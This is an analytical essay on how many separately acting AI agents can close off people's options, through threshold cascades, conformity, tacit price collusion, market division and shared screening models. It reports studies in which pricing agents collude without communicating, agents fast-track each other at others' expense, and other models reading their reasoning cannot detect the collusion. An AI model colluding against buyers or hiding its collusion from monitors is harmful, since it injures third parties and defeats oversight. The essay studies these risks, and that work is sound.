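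The bystanders who sustain such norms do not individually dominate anyone, but women remain subject to the norms even when there is no mugger in the park. Gädeke calls this systemic domination. It requires no particular dominator, but it does not fit the applicants well, because her examples involve norms that mark some people as inferior, and the applicants are just people who need a service. Her account would fit them better if refusing the feed came to mark people as suspicious, so that employers and neighbours treated them worse too.

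Bryan's account of domination does not require stigma. Gourevitch holds that workers are dominated because they have no reasonable alternative to selling their labour. Bryan agrees that this is one form of domination but thinks there are others. An independent app developer has an alternative to a job but still depends on Apple and Google, which set the terms of their app stores. So Bryan asks how far people depend on others' cooperation to meet their needs through work, and whether they can force those others to take their interests into account.

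Bryan is writing about work, but we can ask his questions about the applicants too. The answers suggest domination, since the applicants need a provider and have no influence on the terms. If 5,000 places came without the feed, they would have no more influence, though many more of them would have a reasonable alternative. Bryan allows that domination can be more or less severe. He needs to, because otherwise his test would count a mildly dissatisfied customer as just as dominated as someone who could lose her home.

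### What if everyone's agent is equally strong?

Krier's proposal to give everyone a personal AI agent would not solve the problem, even if the agents were equally capable. A better negotiator does not change what each side loses if there is no deal, and the applicant still has much more to lose.

Suppose there are no providers. The 10,000 people supply each other with rooms, lifts and childcare, and everyone's AI agent refuses to deal with people who do not share a data feed. Nobody has more power than anybody else, but a person who wants to keep her data to herself must still share it or do without what the others supply.

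Jaarte would say that nobody dominates her, because he thinks domination requires unequal power. In any complex economy, we all depend on large numbers of strangers. If that were enough for domination, we could escape it only by returning to life in small tribes. He also points to democracy, where each losing voter has as much power over each winner as that winner has over them. Schmidt disagrees, since people with equal power to harm each other may still lack control over what the others do, which he calls mutual domination.

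Gädeke agrees with Schmidt that domination can persist when both sides can deter each other, but she denies that the domination is then mutual. In her example of a sexist society, a woman who carried a gun would still have a lower standing than the mugger.

Schmidt seems to be right about the 10,000. The objector can refuse to deal with any other person, but that person still has 9,998 others to deal with. She is the equal of each of them but has no control over them as a group. By Jaarte's own standard, she controls the interference only if she can force enough of them to consider her interests, and she can't. He avoids calling this domination only because he also requires unequal power. He concedes that a permanent minority can suffer some other harm to its standing, and the people who object to the feed may well be such a minority. We can drop his requirement without condemning every complex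 economy, because we can still ask whether anyone's basic liberties are at stake. They would be if she could not find a room, but not if she missed a lift.

### What if any possible coalition counts?

Republicans object to power over someone even when nobody uses it. Thomas Simpson's "The Impossibility of Republican Freedom" (2017) raises a problem for this view. A large enough group of people could always interfere with you if they joined forces, so if the mere possibility is enough for domination, everyone is always dominated, whatever institutions we have. For example, the 200 providers could agree to turn away one particular person, or any 100 applicants could agree to take all the places without the feed.

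Frank Lovett and Pettit published a reply in 2018, and their theories contain two conditions that would rule out most groups of scattered agents. Pettit requires a capacity that is "more or less ready to be exercised". Gädeke explains that a villain who has left his gun at home therefore does not yet dominate anyone in the park. Lovett, whom Jaarte quotes, requires the members of a team to become aware that they all want to work together for some purpose.

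Strangers seldom meet either condition. Schmidt relies on this in discussing John Gray's example of a telephone system that cannot carry everyone's calls at once. The other subscribers could block your call only by acting together, and they usually don't coordinate well enough to have much power over you.

AI agents might coordinate much better than people. If Krier is right that large coalitions could form almost instantly, the agents of 200 providers could agree in seconds to exclude someone, a capacity nearly as ready to use as a mugger's gun. Pettit's condition would then rule out far fewer coalitions, though Lovett's would still rule out agents with no common purpose. But a person who is safe only because 200 agents have not yet exchanged a message is in much the same position as the slave with the kind master.

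It is uncertain how quickly this will become a practical problem. The booking experiment by Chugh and colleagues suggests that agents do not necessarily cooperate well even when they can exchange messages.

Jaarte avoids Simpson's objection because, on his definition, a diffuse collective dominates people only through what its members are actually disposed to do. So if the 198 separate providers all dropped the feed, their domination of the applicants would end, even though they could all bring it back. A single company that owned all 198 would still dominate the applicants after dropping the feed, because it could bring it back at any time. Jaarte can therefore explain what is wrong with the 198 existing policies, but not why a blacklist the providers could draw up later is worrying. Republicans who share that worry need to count at least some coalitions that have not yet formed as dominating.

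Easy coordination could also give the applicants more control. If 9,900 of them refused the feed together, the 198 providers would have no customers. If the service were housing, landlords would still have the advantage, because most can leave a flat empty for a month more easily than a family can go a month without a home.

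## How could rule-abiding AI agents close off people's options?

The 198 AI agents that require the data feed never consulted each other, so their shared policy must have another explanation. Perhaps each agent adopted the policy once enough others had. Agents can also move towards similar prices or terms by reacting to their rivals. If many of them run on similar models, they may all turn away the same people.

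### A policy that spreads by thresholds

Suppose that no provider requires the feed at first, and that the 200 agents then follow these policies:

- 20 agents require the feed whatever the others do.
- 178 agents each wait until a certain number of others require it. That number is 1 for the first of them, 2 for the next, and so on up to 178 for the last.
- 2 agents never require it.

Once the 20 have acted, the agents that were waiting for 1 to 20 others to act do the same, which brings the total to 40. Those waiting for 21 to 40 others then follow, which makes 60. After nine rounds, 198 agents require the feed. The table shows how this affects 3,000 people who object to the feed, assuming they take places that don't require it while any remain.

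| Round | Providers that require the feed | Places without the feed | Objectors who miss out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 9,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 6,000 | 0 |
| 6 | 140 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 7 | 160 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 180 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 9 | 198 | 100 | 2,900 |

Waiting like this is reasonable for a single provider, because an agent that asks for data while few others do risks losing customers, and one that still doesn't ask once most others do may fall behind. During the first six rounds, nobody who objects is shut out. The 20 agents that start asking in the seventh round shut out 1,000 people by doing the same thing 120 agents had already done without shutting anyone out.

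The sociologist Mark Granovetter introduced threshold models in 1978, partly to explain why one crowd riots and a very similar crowd does not. In these models, the outcome can depend heavily on a few participants. If the first 20 agents had never asked for data, none of the 178 would have asked either, and all 10,000 places would have come without the feed. If one of the 20 had asked and the other 19 had refused for good, all 178 would still have followed, one at a time, leaving 1,050 places without the feed. So someone who knew only the policies of the 178 agents could not tell whether people would have plenty of alternatives or very few.

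Getting rid of the feed later could be difficult. Suppose the 20 agents that started the process drop the requirement, and the others apply their thresholds in reverse. The agent that needs to see 178 others sees only 177, so it drops the requirement too. Then the agent that needs to see 177 sees only 176, and the feed disappears one provider at a time. But if even one of the original 20 keeps the requirement, no other agent has a reason to drop it. And if agents don't reconsider a policy once they have built a service around it, the feed will stay even after all 20 have dropped the requirement.

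### Do language models follow a majority?

The thresholds in this example are assumed, and real agents may not behave this way. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they could. It describes simulations of groups of agents, usually 50, that all ran on the same language model. Each agent held one of two opposed opinions, such as globalism and nationalism. At each step the program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of what all the others supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, no instruction to agree and nothing to gain by agreeing. The simulations covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

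They describe the state of a group by a number *m*, which is 1 if everyone supports opinion A, −1 if everyone supports opinion B, and 0 if the group is evenly split. The probability that an agent chooses A fits one formula for almost all models and opinions:

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(β × (*m* + *h*)))

Here tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* measures how far it leans towards A by itself. If β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A about 60% of the time. If 95% of the group supports B, it chooses A only about 4% of the time. A group that starts with this majority for B will tend to keep it, although every member leans towards A. For β = 2, a majority for B can persist in this way whenever *h* is smaller than about 0.27.

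The simulations confirmed this. When agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B started evenly split between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, they always moved towards self-identification. When 45 of the 50 started with biological sex classification, virtually every group ended up there. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups running on the same model always came back to renewables. For more than 60% of the opinion pairs, a starting majority could trap a group of Gemma agents in an opinion it would otherwise have left, compared with about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for GPT-5 mini.

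De Marzo and colleagues also added 35 stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On the first pair of opinions, the 50 ordinary agents kept the stubborn agents' view after the removal, which resembles the case where the feed outlasts the 20 agents that introduced it. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

The word "misalignment" in the study's title is stronger than the simulations justify. It refers to a group that ends up with the opposite opinion to the one it would reach from an even start, and whether this is bad depends on the opinion. The agents also had little to go on except the majority. They saw only a list of opinions and had to answer with one of the two, and none of the nine models reasoned at length first. A provider's agent would have revenue figures and a principal with its own interests. These might easily outweigh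 what other providers do, but they might also be the reason to copy them.

Uncertainty probably also makes agents more likely to copy each other. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) mentions research in which language-model agents revised their choices when they had little confidence in their own view and others seemed sure of theirs. Similarly, an agent that cannot tell how customers will react to a data requirement may have no better information than the behaviour of 100 competitors.

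### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers can also converge without copying anyone, if each learns that undercutting the others is unprofitable. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to, and the law mostly tolerates it. Many have thought that people could hardly sustain it without communicating. In the pricing experiments described here, the sellers could not message each other. Agents that bargained over prices by message would be a different case, because they would no longer be deciding separately.

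*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports on a simulated market with two sellers, each an agent running on a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Their products cost $1 to make, and each agent set its price 300 times. The simulation ran 20 times, always starting with prices within five cents of the competitive level of $1.47. If both sellers charged $1.93, they would together make as much profit as a monopolist.

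When the agents were instructed only to maximise profit, the average price rose to $1.67. Each seller earned $27.36 a round, compared with $22.30 under competition and $33.75 under perfect collusion. They captured 44% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought ((27.36 − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30)).

The demand formula in this market also includes the option to buy nothing, so we can infer from the sales figures how many people the higher prices drove away.

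| Case | Average price | Share of the extra profit | Potential buyers, out of 100, who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (calculated) | $1.47 | 0% | 6 |
| Agents told to maximise profit | $1.67 | 44% | 13 |
| Agents told to maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 19% | 30 |
| Perfect collusion (calculated) | $1.93 | 100% | 27 |

The instruction to avoid collusion left buyers worse off. The sellers charged more but earned less, which suggests that the warning confused the small model rather than teaching it to collude in secret. Similar warnings worked better on GPT-5.4. The figures are rough because results varied a lot between runs.

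In another test, the researchers altered the model's internal activations, which moved the sellers' share of the extra profit between 1% and 78%. Other language models read the reasoning the agents wrote before setting prices and rated it about equally collusive throughout. So a provider that read its agent's reasoning would not learn much about whether the agent was competing.

These results build on work by Fish and colleagues (2024), who found that agents using GPT-4 could keep prices high if they had a place to write notes to themselves. Lin and colleagues (2024) then found that agents told only to maximise profit also divided markets between them. Dividing a market closes off options more directly than a high price does. If two sellers don't sell to each other's customers, every customer has only one seller to buy from.

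The experiment that comes closest to showing people losing a way out is in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to move jobs up the queue. In some runs, two agents fast-tracked each other and delayed the rest, which had to accept slower service or could not finish their jobs. Seller agents in the same study drifted towards high prices, and telling them to behave fairly often did not stop such behaviour.

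Critics object that simulations of this kind leave out most of what makes collusion difficult, such as uncertain demand, new competitors and large numbers of firms. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* replies that real markets also have features that make collusion easier, including stable sets of competitors and predictable seasons. Both points are fair, but the paper's pricing experiments had two or three sellers, which is a serious problem for applying the results to the 200 providers. With three sellers, each can see at once who has cut its price and respond, but this is much harder with 200.

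The 198 providers do not need tacit collusion to keep the feed in the constructed example. Every place is taken, so no provider could gain customers by dropping the feed, whatever it expected the others to do. If the market had many empty places, a provider that dropped the feed could fill them with people who object to it, so one would expect competition to remove the feed. The 198 would then keep it only if each expected the others to follow at once and leave it no better off, and tacit collusion of this kind could explain why the feed survived.

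### When the same people are refused everywhere

So far the 200 agents have admitted anyone who accepts their terms. Many real systems choose between applicants, and an applicant's options then depend on how often those systems make the same choice. Suppose ten employers each use software that rejects 42% of applicants. If their decisions were independent, someone who applied to all ten would have about one chance in 6,000 of being rejected by all of them. If all ten used the same software with the same settings, the chance would be 42%.

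Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied this in a real market, using records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants for other firms. Applicants play online games meant to measure things like attitudes to risk, and a model for each position uses the results to recommend them or not. The records cover 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers from the end of 2018 to the end of 2022. On average, the models turned down 42% of the applications for a position, and applicants they turn down are unlikely to reach a human recruiter. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none.

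That is far below 42%, but far more than independent decisions would produce. One reason is that applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so every employer's model used the same results. Another is that 42 models served more than one company, though few people applied to the same model twice.

The team compared its data with an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that study, about as many invented applicants were rejected everywhere as would be expected if the companies had decided independently. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess in their own data may be specific to centralised screening. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers try to make invented applicants equally attractive to employers, whereas real applicants differ, and some of the 4% may have been poorly suited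 to most of these jobs. The team had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, as they acknowledge, so nobody can say how much of the 4% this explains.

The pymetrics models are older and much simpler than today's language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used language models to match real CVs with real job descriptions. They compared settings ranging from every firm using the same model to every firm picking one at random. The models tended to make the same mistakes, and every model rejected some of the same people, so switching to a different company's model doesn't guarantee a second opinion.

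Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the point in training where this agreement arises. They tested ten open models from ten developers, comparing the raw version of each, which has only learnt to predict text, with the finished version, which post-training has taught to follow instructions. Each model chose which of two applicants to call for an interview. The researchers generated the applicants from real labour-market data, varied the names and graduation dates to signal race, sex and age, and repeated every choice 20 times.

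An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half the time. The raw models excluded 5.6% of applicants and the finished ones 17.3%. If each model had tossed a coin, the figure would have been about 1%. The finished models agreed more mainly because they gave more weight to skills and experience, which is what an employer would want. But they also excluded older applicants more often, on average 20.1% of those over 45 compared with 14.5% of those under 35.

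The 17.3% figure overstates how often someone would be rejected everywhere, because all ten models compared the applicant with the same rival. Someone who loses to a strong candidate at one firm will probably face a weaker one at another. The profiles were also short lists of traits, not full CVs, and every model was small enough to run on a single graphics card. The increase from 5.6% to 17.3% is more informative than either figure, because both versions were tested on the same comparisons.

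### Does a shared model leave fewer people with a place?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the worry about repeated refusal rests partly on a mistake, because if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one whether or not employers share a model. Suppose three candidates apply to two firms that each hire one person. If both firms rank the candidates the same way, the first firm hires the top candidate and the second hires the runner-up. If they rank them differently, two people still get jobs and one does not. Either way, if we know nothing about the rankings, each candidate has a one in three chance of being left out.

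Their argument applies well to the constructed example. Suppose the two providers without the feed now use AI to screen applicants, each turns away 30% as unsuitable, and 3,000 people who object to the feed apply to both. If the two models decide independently, both providers will turn away the same 270 people. If the providers use the same model, both will turn away the same 900. In either case, 100 people get a place without the feed and 2,900 do not.

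So a shared model does not reduce the number of exits, but it changes who can use them. In Cohen's locked room, everyone could get to the key, though only one person could use it. With a shared model, 900 people cannot get to the key at all, so the reply that each applicant could have found a way out is false of them from the start. Hedden and Raghavan might say that only who gets a place in the end matters, although they concede that many theorists think chances matter too. The 900 have reason to side with those theorists, particularly if the same model decides their next application.

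The argument also depends on a fixed number of places. A bank that opens an account for everyone who passes a check has no such limit. If every bank runs the same check, more people will be left without an account than if each bank ran its own. Hedden and Raghavan consider a similar case in hiring, where every firm takes anyone who scores above some threshold. They answer that this amounts to assuming there are more jobs when firms use different models. This is a good answer about jobs but not about bank accounts, because a bank can always open another account.

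They also point out an advantage of a shared model. If one model makes all the decisions, anyone who suspects discrimination knows which model to examine, while the combined effect of 200 different models is much harder to trace. This is true, but it helps only if someone has the right to examine the model.

### Has anyone counted the exits?

None of these studies measures how many acceptable options people have left. De Marzo and colleagues measured opinions, the pricing experiments measured prices and profits, and Bone and colleagues measured choices between invented applicants.

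The closest thing to a count of people rejected by every model is a simulation by Bommasani and colleagues. They asked pymetrics to run a random sample of its past applicants through its models, and got results for 939 people on 495 models. Every person was recommended by at least 52 models. The researchers also estimated that someone applying only for the kinds of positions similar applicants had sought would need 25 applications to bring her risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models decided independently.

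This is fairly reassuring about the screening, but it covers only the first step, since a recruiter may still reject a recommended application. The simulation also cannot show whether the 52 positions were in the right country, paid enough to live on or were already filled.

To find out whether people are forced, researchers would have to follow particular people, record what offers they could still get, and establish how bad it would be for them to go without. They would also have to know whether people accepted the terms for lack of anything better. Coercion, or even force, can therefore only be inferred from the existing results. The inference is safest for the cascade, where the loss of options follows from the assumed thresholds, but there it depends entirely on whether real agents have such thresholds.

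Lee and colleagues add a more general reason for caution. They argue that a real society of AI agents would have four features: agents with their own objectives, common rules, the autonomy to decide how to act, and large numbers interacting over a long time. In their view, no existing experiment has all four. Price experiments, for example, tend to have agents with separate interests but very few of them, while the largest simulations have thousands of agents that do not really compete. The 200 providers are numerous and compete with each other, so they fall between the two kinds of experiment.

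### Processes that outlast any agent

Some writers expect such effects to go much further than a data feed. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine being the cause. He attributes the outcome to processes that depend little on which agents carry out which parts, and gives wars and economies as examples of such processes. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, argues that roles and market structure, such as the presence of monopolies or unions, explain these outcomes better than the actions of particular firms do.

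We can calculate the degree to which the threshold example has this property. If we replaced any 19 of the 198 agents with agents that never ask for data, the remaining 179 would still end up requiring the feed, because the process stops early only if 20 or more agents drop out. Persuading 19 providers to change their minds would create 950 more places without the feed, a great success by ordinary standards, but it would not stop any other provider from adopting it.

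In one of Critch's stories, AI-managed companies trade more and more with each other because they are faster than companies that wait for people. Competition rewards the companies that produce the most, and eventually they use up resources that humans need to live. One can object that AI managers loyal to their owners would not let this happen, since the owners need air and water too.

Rule-abiding AI agents could close off people's options because an agent's loyalty to its own principal does not settle how it should deal with other agents' principals. In one scenario, each company's board tells its AI manager to move faster because other companies are moving faster, though all the boards might prefer that everybody slowed down. Every manager obeys, but the boards get a result that none of them wanted because they failed to agree on a better one. Yet managers this capable would presumably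 also be good at reaching agreements. Whether such scenarios are plausible therefore depends mainly on whether AI makes it easier to agree as quickly as it makes it easier to compete.

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and others called a related worry gradual disempowerment. Companies and governments have to take some account of what people want because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over more of these roles, companies and governments need people less, and people lose influence although nobody takes it from them by force. In Robert Hale's terms, people lose their coercive weapons, since a worker whose labour nobody needs gains nothing by withholding it.

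The applicants in the constructed example are not yet in that position, since the providers still need customers. Their problem is that each of them alone is worth little to a provider. Gradual disempowerment would make this worse by reducing what they could withhold even if they all acted together. But it is a forecast about whole societies, and experiments with 50 agents or two sellers do little to confirm it.

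### Could capable delegates reopen the exits?

The opposing argument is that personal AI agents of the kind Krier proposes should free people, if much of what traps them is the difficulty of searching and bargaining. Faster searching would help the applicants less than being able to find other people who want the same thing and bargain together.

Suppose a customer's data are worth $5 a month to a provider, and each of the 2,900 objectors without a suitable place would pay $8 a month to keep hers private. Any price between $5 and $8 would leave both sides better off. The 2,900 would exactly fill 58 providers, so their agents would need to get 58 providers to drop the feed in return for payment, and persuade the customers there who don't mind the feed to move elsewhere. This would be too complicated for people to arrange, but agents might do it in an afternoon. There would then be 3,000 places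 without the feed, and nobody who objected would have to accept it.

This is a serious answer to the cascade because it gives each provider a reason to drop the feed whatever the others do. But it works only for people who can pay, and some who object to the feed may not have $5 a month to spare. It also requires the providers' agents to respond more to offers of money than to the other 140 providers that keep the feed.

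Delegates would also help against repeated refusal, since sending 25 applications instead of 10 is a burden for a person and easy for software. But then everyone's agent will send 25 applications, or 500. Positions that used pymetrics already received about 2,400 applications each, far more than recruiters could read, which is why employers wanted screening software. More applications would give employers a stronger reason to rely on it, and if the software is similar everywhere, the extra applications will mostly get the same answer.

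A more ambitious version of the argument is that faithful agents would let people keep their share of influence in general. Other people's AI systems could use any strategy that a rich company's AI uses to get ahead, so everyone would end up with roughly the share of wealth and power they started with. This would be a good reply to the fear of gradual disempowerment if the agents were all about equally capable and equally loyal. In Anthropic's trial, people with a weaker model got worse prices without noticing, which shows how the condition of equal capability could fail.

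Even if both conditions hold, a person can keep her share and still lose options. Among 10,000 equals whose agents all insist on the feed, someone who objects to it keeps her share but cannot get a room without it. Her agent could change this only by finding enough people who would rather do without the feed and getting them to act together. If enough such people exist, it may be able to do this faster than she could.

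## Why do rules for individual agents not catch it?

Developers could try to prevent such shortages by building rules into each agent. An agent-level rule is one that we can check by looking only at the agent's own conduct, such as a rule against lying. Developers have good reason to prefer these rules, because a company can train its own models but has no control over its rivals' models. Would any such rule have stopped the 198 agents from requiring the feed?

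### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it to train them. Claude acts for its principals but should still consider other people's interests. When it negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side "but without representing their interests". Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others.

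If a provider's agent ran on Claude, an applicant who chatted with it would have more protection than that. Anthropic counts the users of a company's Claude-based service as principals too, even though the agent works mainly for the company. The company may restrict what Claude does for them, but may not turn it against their basic interests. Claude should not pressure them with threats or false urgency, or help anyone collect their data illegally. It should also be willing to tell them what it cannot help with, so that they can seek help elsewhere. All 198 agents could meet these standards and still refuse to admit the applicant without the feed. If one refused her, she could try the other 199 providers, but 197 of them would refuse her for the same reason.

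Anthropic also lists considerations for weighing a possible harm, including how severe it is, how many people it affects, whether they consented, and what difference Claude's own action makes. Most of these make a single provider's feed look minor, because the applicant agreed to the terms, one provider has only 50 customers, and she would have met the same demand almost everywhere else. Asking what difference one action makes is usually sensible, but when many agents cause a harm together, each agent's action makes very little difference.

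Anthropic does address some effects of scale. It asks Claude to think of its answers as policies because many people send it similar messages. If someone asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, Claude should imagine 1,000 different people sending that message and look for the best way to respond to all of them. Anthropic also warns that Claude can repeat errors across conversations and could make people's views more alike. In these cases one model affects many people, but the applicants face many agents, which may run on different models and work for different companies.

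A passage about power comes closer to covering this case. People who seize power illegitimately have usually needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, as an employee might refuse to violate antitrust law. A single refusal matters even if it could not stop the plan alone. But the 198 agents are not carrying out anyone's plan, and no provider has more than 0.5% of the places.

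Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, so a Claude model might still conclude that a nearly universal data requirement is harmful. But it would first have to find out how common the requirement is. Even then, Anthropic would want it to raise concerns or decline the task rather than take drastic steps on its own.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Such a framework can address joint effects only through its instructions to each model, so it matters whether any instruction to a single agent could be enough to address them.

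### Four rules for 198 agents

Here are four rules that a developer might give to every agent:

1. Make no threats.
2. Leave no one worse off than the baseline.
3. Leave no one without an acceptable alternative.
4. Act only on a policy that you could accept if all similar agents adopted it.

All 198 agents obey the rules about threats and the baseline, because an applicant who refuses an agent's offer stays where she was. They would also obey the baseline rule as a group, since without them 9,900 people would have no service. Applying the rule this way would not help, because it is about gains and losses and the applicants complain about a lack of choice.

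All 198 providers obey the rule about acceptable alternatives on its natural reading, which is that the people an agent deals with must have an acceptable alternative to dealing with it. An applicant who dislikes one provider can go to another. She has no alternative to sharing her data, but no single provider has taken that alternative away from her.

We could read the rule more strictly, so that an agent breaks it by withholding a way out from anyone who has no other. Suppose 3,000 people object to the feed and going without the service is unacceptable. Then each of the 198 agents breaks the rule, because each could let 50 more people avoid the feed. If only 80 people object, none of the agents breaks it, even though they all behave as before. In the threshold example, the first 140 agents to require the feed would have complied on the day they adopted it and broken the rule a round later,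 without changing anything. The stricter rule does apply to the agents requiring the feed, but it is no longer an agent-level rule, because an auditor would have to know how many people object and what the other 199 providers are doing.

### What one agent can change

An agent is pivotal if its choice alone changes the outcome. If one of the 198 providers stops requiring the feed, 197 still require it, and the number of places without the requirement rises from 100 to 150, which is 1.5% of the 10,000 places. The table shows what happens as more providers do the same, if 3,000 people object.

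| Providers that drop the feed | Places without the feed | Objectors who miss out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2,900 |
| 1 | 150 | 2,850 |
| 20 | 1,100 | 1,900 |
| 57 | 2,950 | 50 |
| 58 | 3,000 | 0 |

Whether an agent is pivotal depends on which outcome we mean. A provider that drops the feed changes the outcome for the 50 people who then get its places, but it can end the shortage only if 57 others have already dropped the feed. Each of the 198 providers can therefore truthfully say that, whatever its own agent did, thousands of people would still have to accept the feed or go without the service.

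### What if all similar agents did the same?

Under the remaining rule, an agent must ignore how little difference its own action makes and ask what would happen if every similar agent acted the same way. This resembles Immanuel Kant's test of whether we could will the principle we act on as a universal law. If all 200 providers required the feed, nobody could avoid it, so the 198 seem to violate the rule.

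The rule rules out requiring the feed only if the policy must be acceptable to applicants as well as providers. A provider could accept a market in which every provider requires the feed, because its places would be full and it would still receive the data.

With that addition, the rule is too strict. If only 80 people object, the two providers without the feed have room for all of them, so the other 198 do no harm by requiring it. The rule would still forbid every provider to require the feed, because the 80 would have no way out if all 200 did. The same reasoning would forbid anyone to become a bus conductor, because if everyone in a city did, it would have no bakers.

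It would be better to make the policy conditional, so that an agent requires the feed only if everyone who objects can still get a place without it. All similar agents could adopt this policy, and the applicants could accept it. To follow it, however, an agent would have to know:

- how many people object, which it cannot tell from how many accept the feed;
- how many places without the feed the other providers offer, and how long they will keep offering them;
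- how bad it would be for the objectors to go without the service;
- which agents count as similar, for example whether those in the next city do.

Even perfect information would not be enough. If 3,000 people object, 60 providers must leave out the feed and 140 may require it, but the policy does not determine which providers should do which. Suppose nobody requires the feed at first and all 200 agents check the market at the same moment. Each sees plenty of places without the feed and starts to require it, so none are left. At the next check they all see the shortage and drop the feed again.

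The agents could avoid this by choosing at random. If each left out the feed with a probability of 30%, 60 would do so on average, but the number would fall below 60 about 47% of the time. To keep the chance of a shortage below 1%, each would have to leave it out with a probability of about 38%. They could do better by agreeing on who drops the feed, but then they would no longer be deciding separately.

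The rule also has trouble with agents that do not follow it. Suppose all 200 agents adopt the policy of requiring the feed as soon as one other provider does. Nobody goes first, so the policy looks harmless, but if one agent requires the feed regardless, the other 199 follow. An agent that drops the feed while 197 others keep it also costs its provider $250 a month, if each customer's data are worth $5 a month as in the earlier example.

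The rule would be easier to apply if all 198 agents ran on the same model. Copies of one model may well reach the same decision for the same reasons, so asking "what if all similar agents did this?" would be close to predicting what they will do. Anthropic's advice to think in policies could be extended to this case, so that Claude imagines other copies making the same choice as well as other people sending the same message. But the copies would still work for different providers, each with its own instructions, and none would see what the others had decided.

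### The precedent of competition law

Competition law has long had to deal with harm that comes from many separate decisions. The United States has prohibited agreements in restraint of trade since 1890, and other large economies have similar laws. If the 198 providers had met and agreed to require the feed, they would have agreed not to compete over privacy, and the authorities could pursue them as a cartel. If they never met and made no agreement, applicants still face the same terms and the same 100 places without the feed, but the providers' conduct is generally lawful.

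Lawyers call this parallel conduct. In a classic example, a petrol station copies the price of the station across the road. Drivers may pay more than they would under competition, though the stations never made an agreement.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it hard to sustain and others find it hard to prove, not because it is harmless. Another reason is that it is unclear what a court could order. It can tell competitors to stop meeting, but a petrol station owner cannot help seeing the price across the road.

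Some think AI agents should get the same tolerance, because managers may lawfully watch their competitors and respond in their own firm's interest, and a stricter standard for software could distort competition. The paper calls treating the two alike a "category error", because the tolerance rests on an assumption about people that does not hold for AI agents. If we permit something only because it is difficult, we should reconsider once it becomes easy. But the evidence that it has become easy comes from experiments with two or three sellers, so the argument is stronger for small markets than for one with 200 providers.

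Others think existing law can adapt. Courts could infer coordination from a market's structure and price patterns, or judge firms by outcomes instead of intentions. The paper objects that prices can be high for innocent reasons, so courts that relied on outcomes would either punish lawful firms or let unlawful ones escape. The same problem arises in the feed, where 198 providers have the same terms. They could have made a secret deal, copied one another, or each discovered separately that data are profitable.

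The paper therefore proposes that AI agents that reason step by step be certified before they make market decisions. Regulators would assume that such agents collude unless firms showed otherwise by testing them in simulated markets like the ones they will work in. The economist Joseph Harrington had earlier suggested checking pricing software either by examining how it reaches its decisions or by testing how it behaves. The paper relies on testing because, in its experiments, reading an agent's reasoning did not reveal whether the agent was colluding.

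Certification might keep prices down, but it would do little for the applicants. While every place is taken, an agent could compete as hard as possible, keep the feed and still earn its certificate. Regulators could instead test whether agents leave people without alternatives, but they would have to simulate the other providers and the applicants. The certificate would be only as reliable as the regulators' assumptions about how those providers and applicants behave.

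Recent legal action in the United States has also focused on firms that do more than decide separately. According to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, California passed a law in 2025 that protects plaintiffs who allege collusion without direct evidence of a conspiracy. The Department of Justice has scrutinised software that uses non-public data to help firms coordinate, and the Federal Trade Commission has investigated pricing algorithms, notably Amazon's, over attempts to eliminate competition or coax competitors into raising prices. These steps may help people who suspect a hidden agreement, but they would not help the applicants, because the 198 providers have not shared data with one another or tried to influence their rivals.

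The right legal response would be harder to determine if rival firms delegated their decisions to the same AI agent. The paper asks whether such decisions can really be independent. If one model chose the terms for all 198 providers, the shared policy would have a single cause, even though no provider had agreed to anything. A law that depends on finding an agreement between firms is poorly suited to this case.

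### Does alignment compose?

An AI system is aligned, roughly, if it acts in line with human intentions or values. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment does not generally compose, meaning that a population of agents can be misaligned even if every agent in it is aligned.

Großmann describes an experiment in which Shen and colleagues compared single agents with organisations of several agents, all running on models trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organisations were better at achieving business goals but followed the constitution's ethical principles less well. In an experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, private communication could lead agents with a shared cooperative goal to pursue conflicting goals. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents interacted could substantially alter their collective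 decision, even with the same models and prompts.

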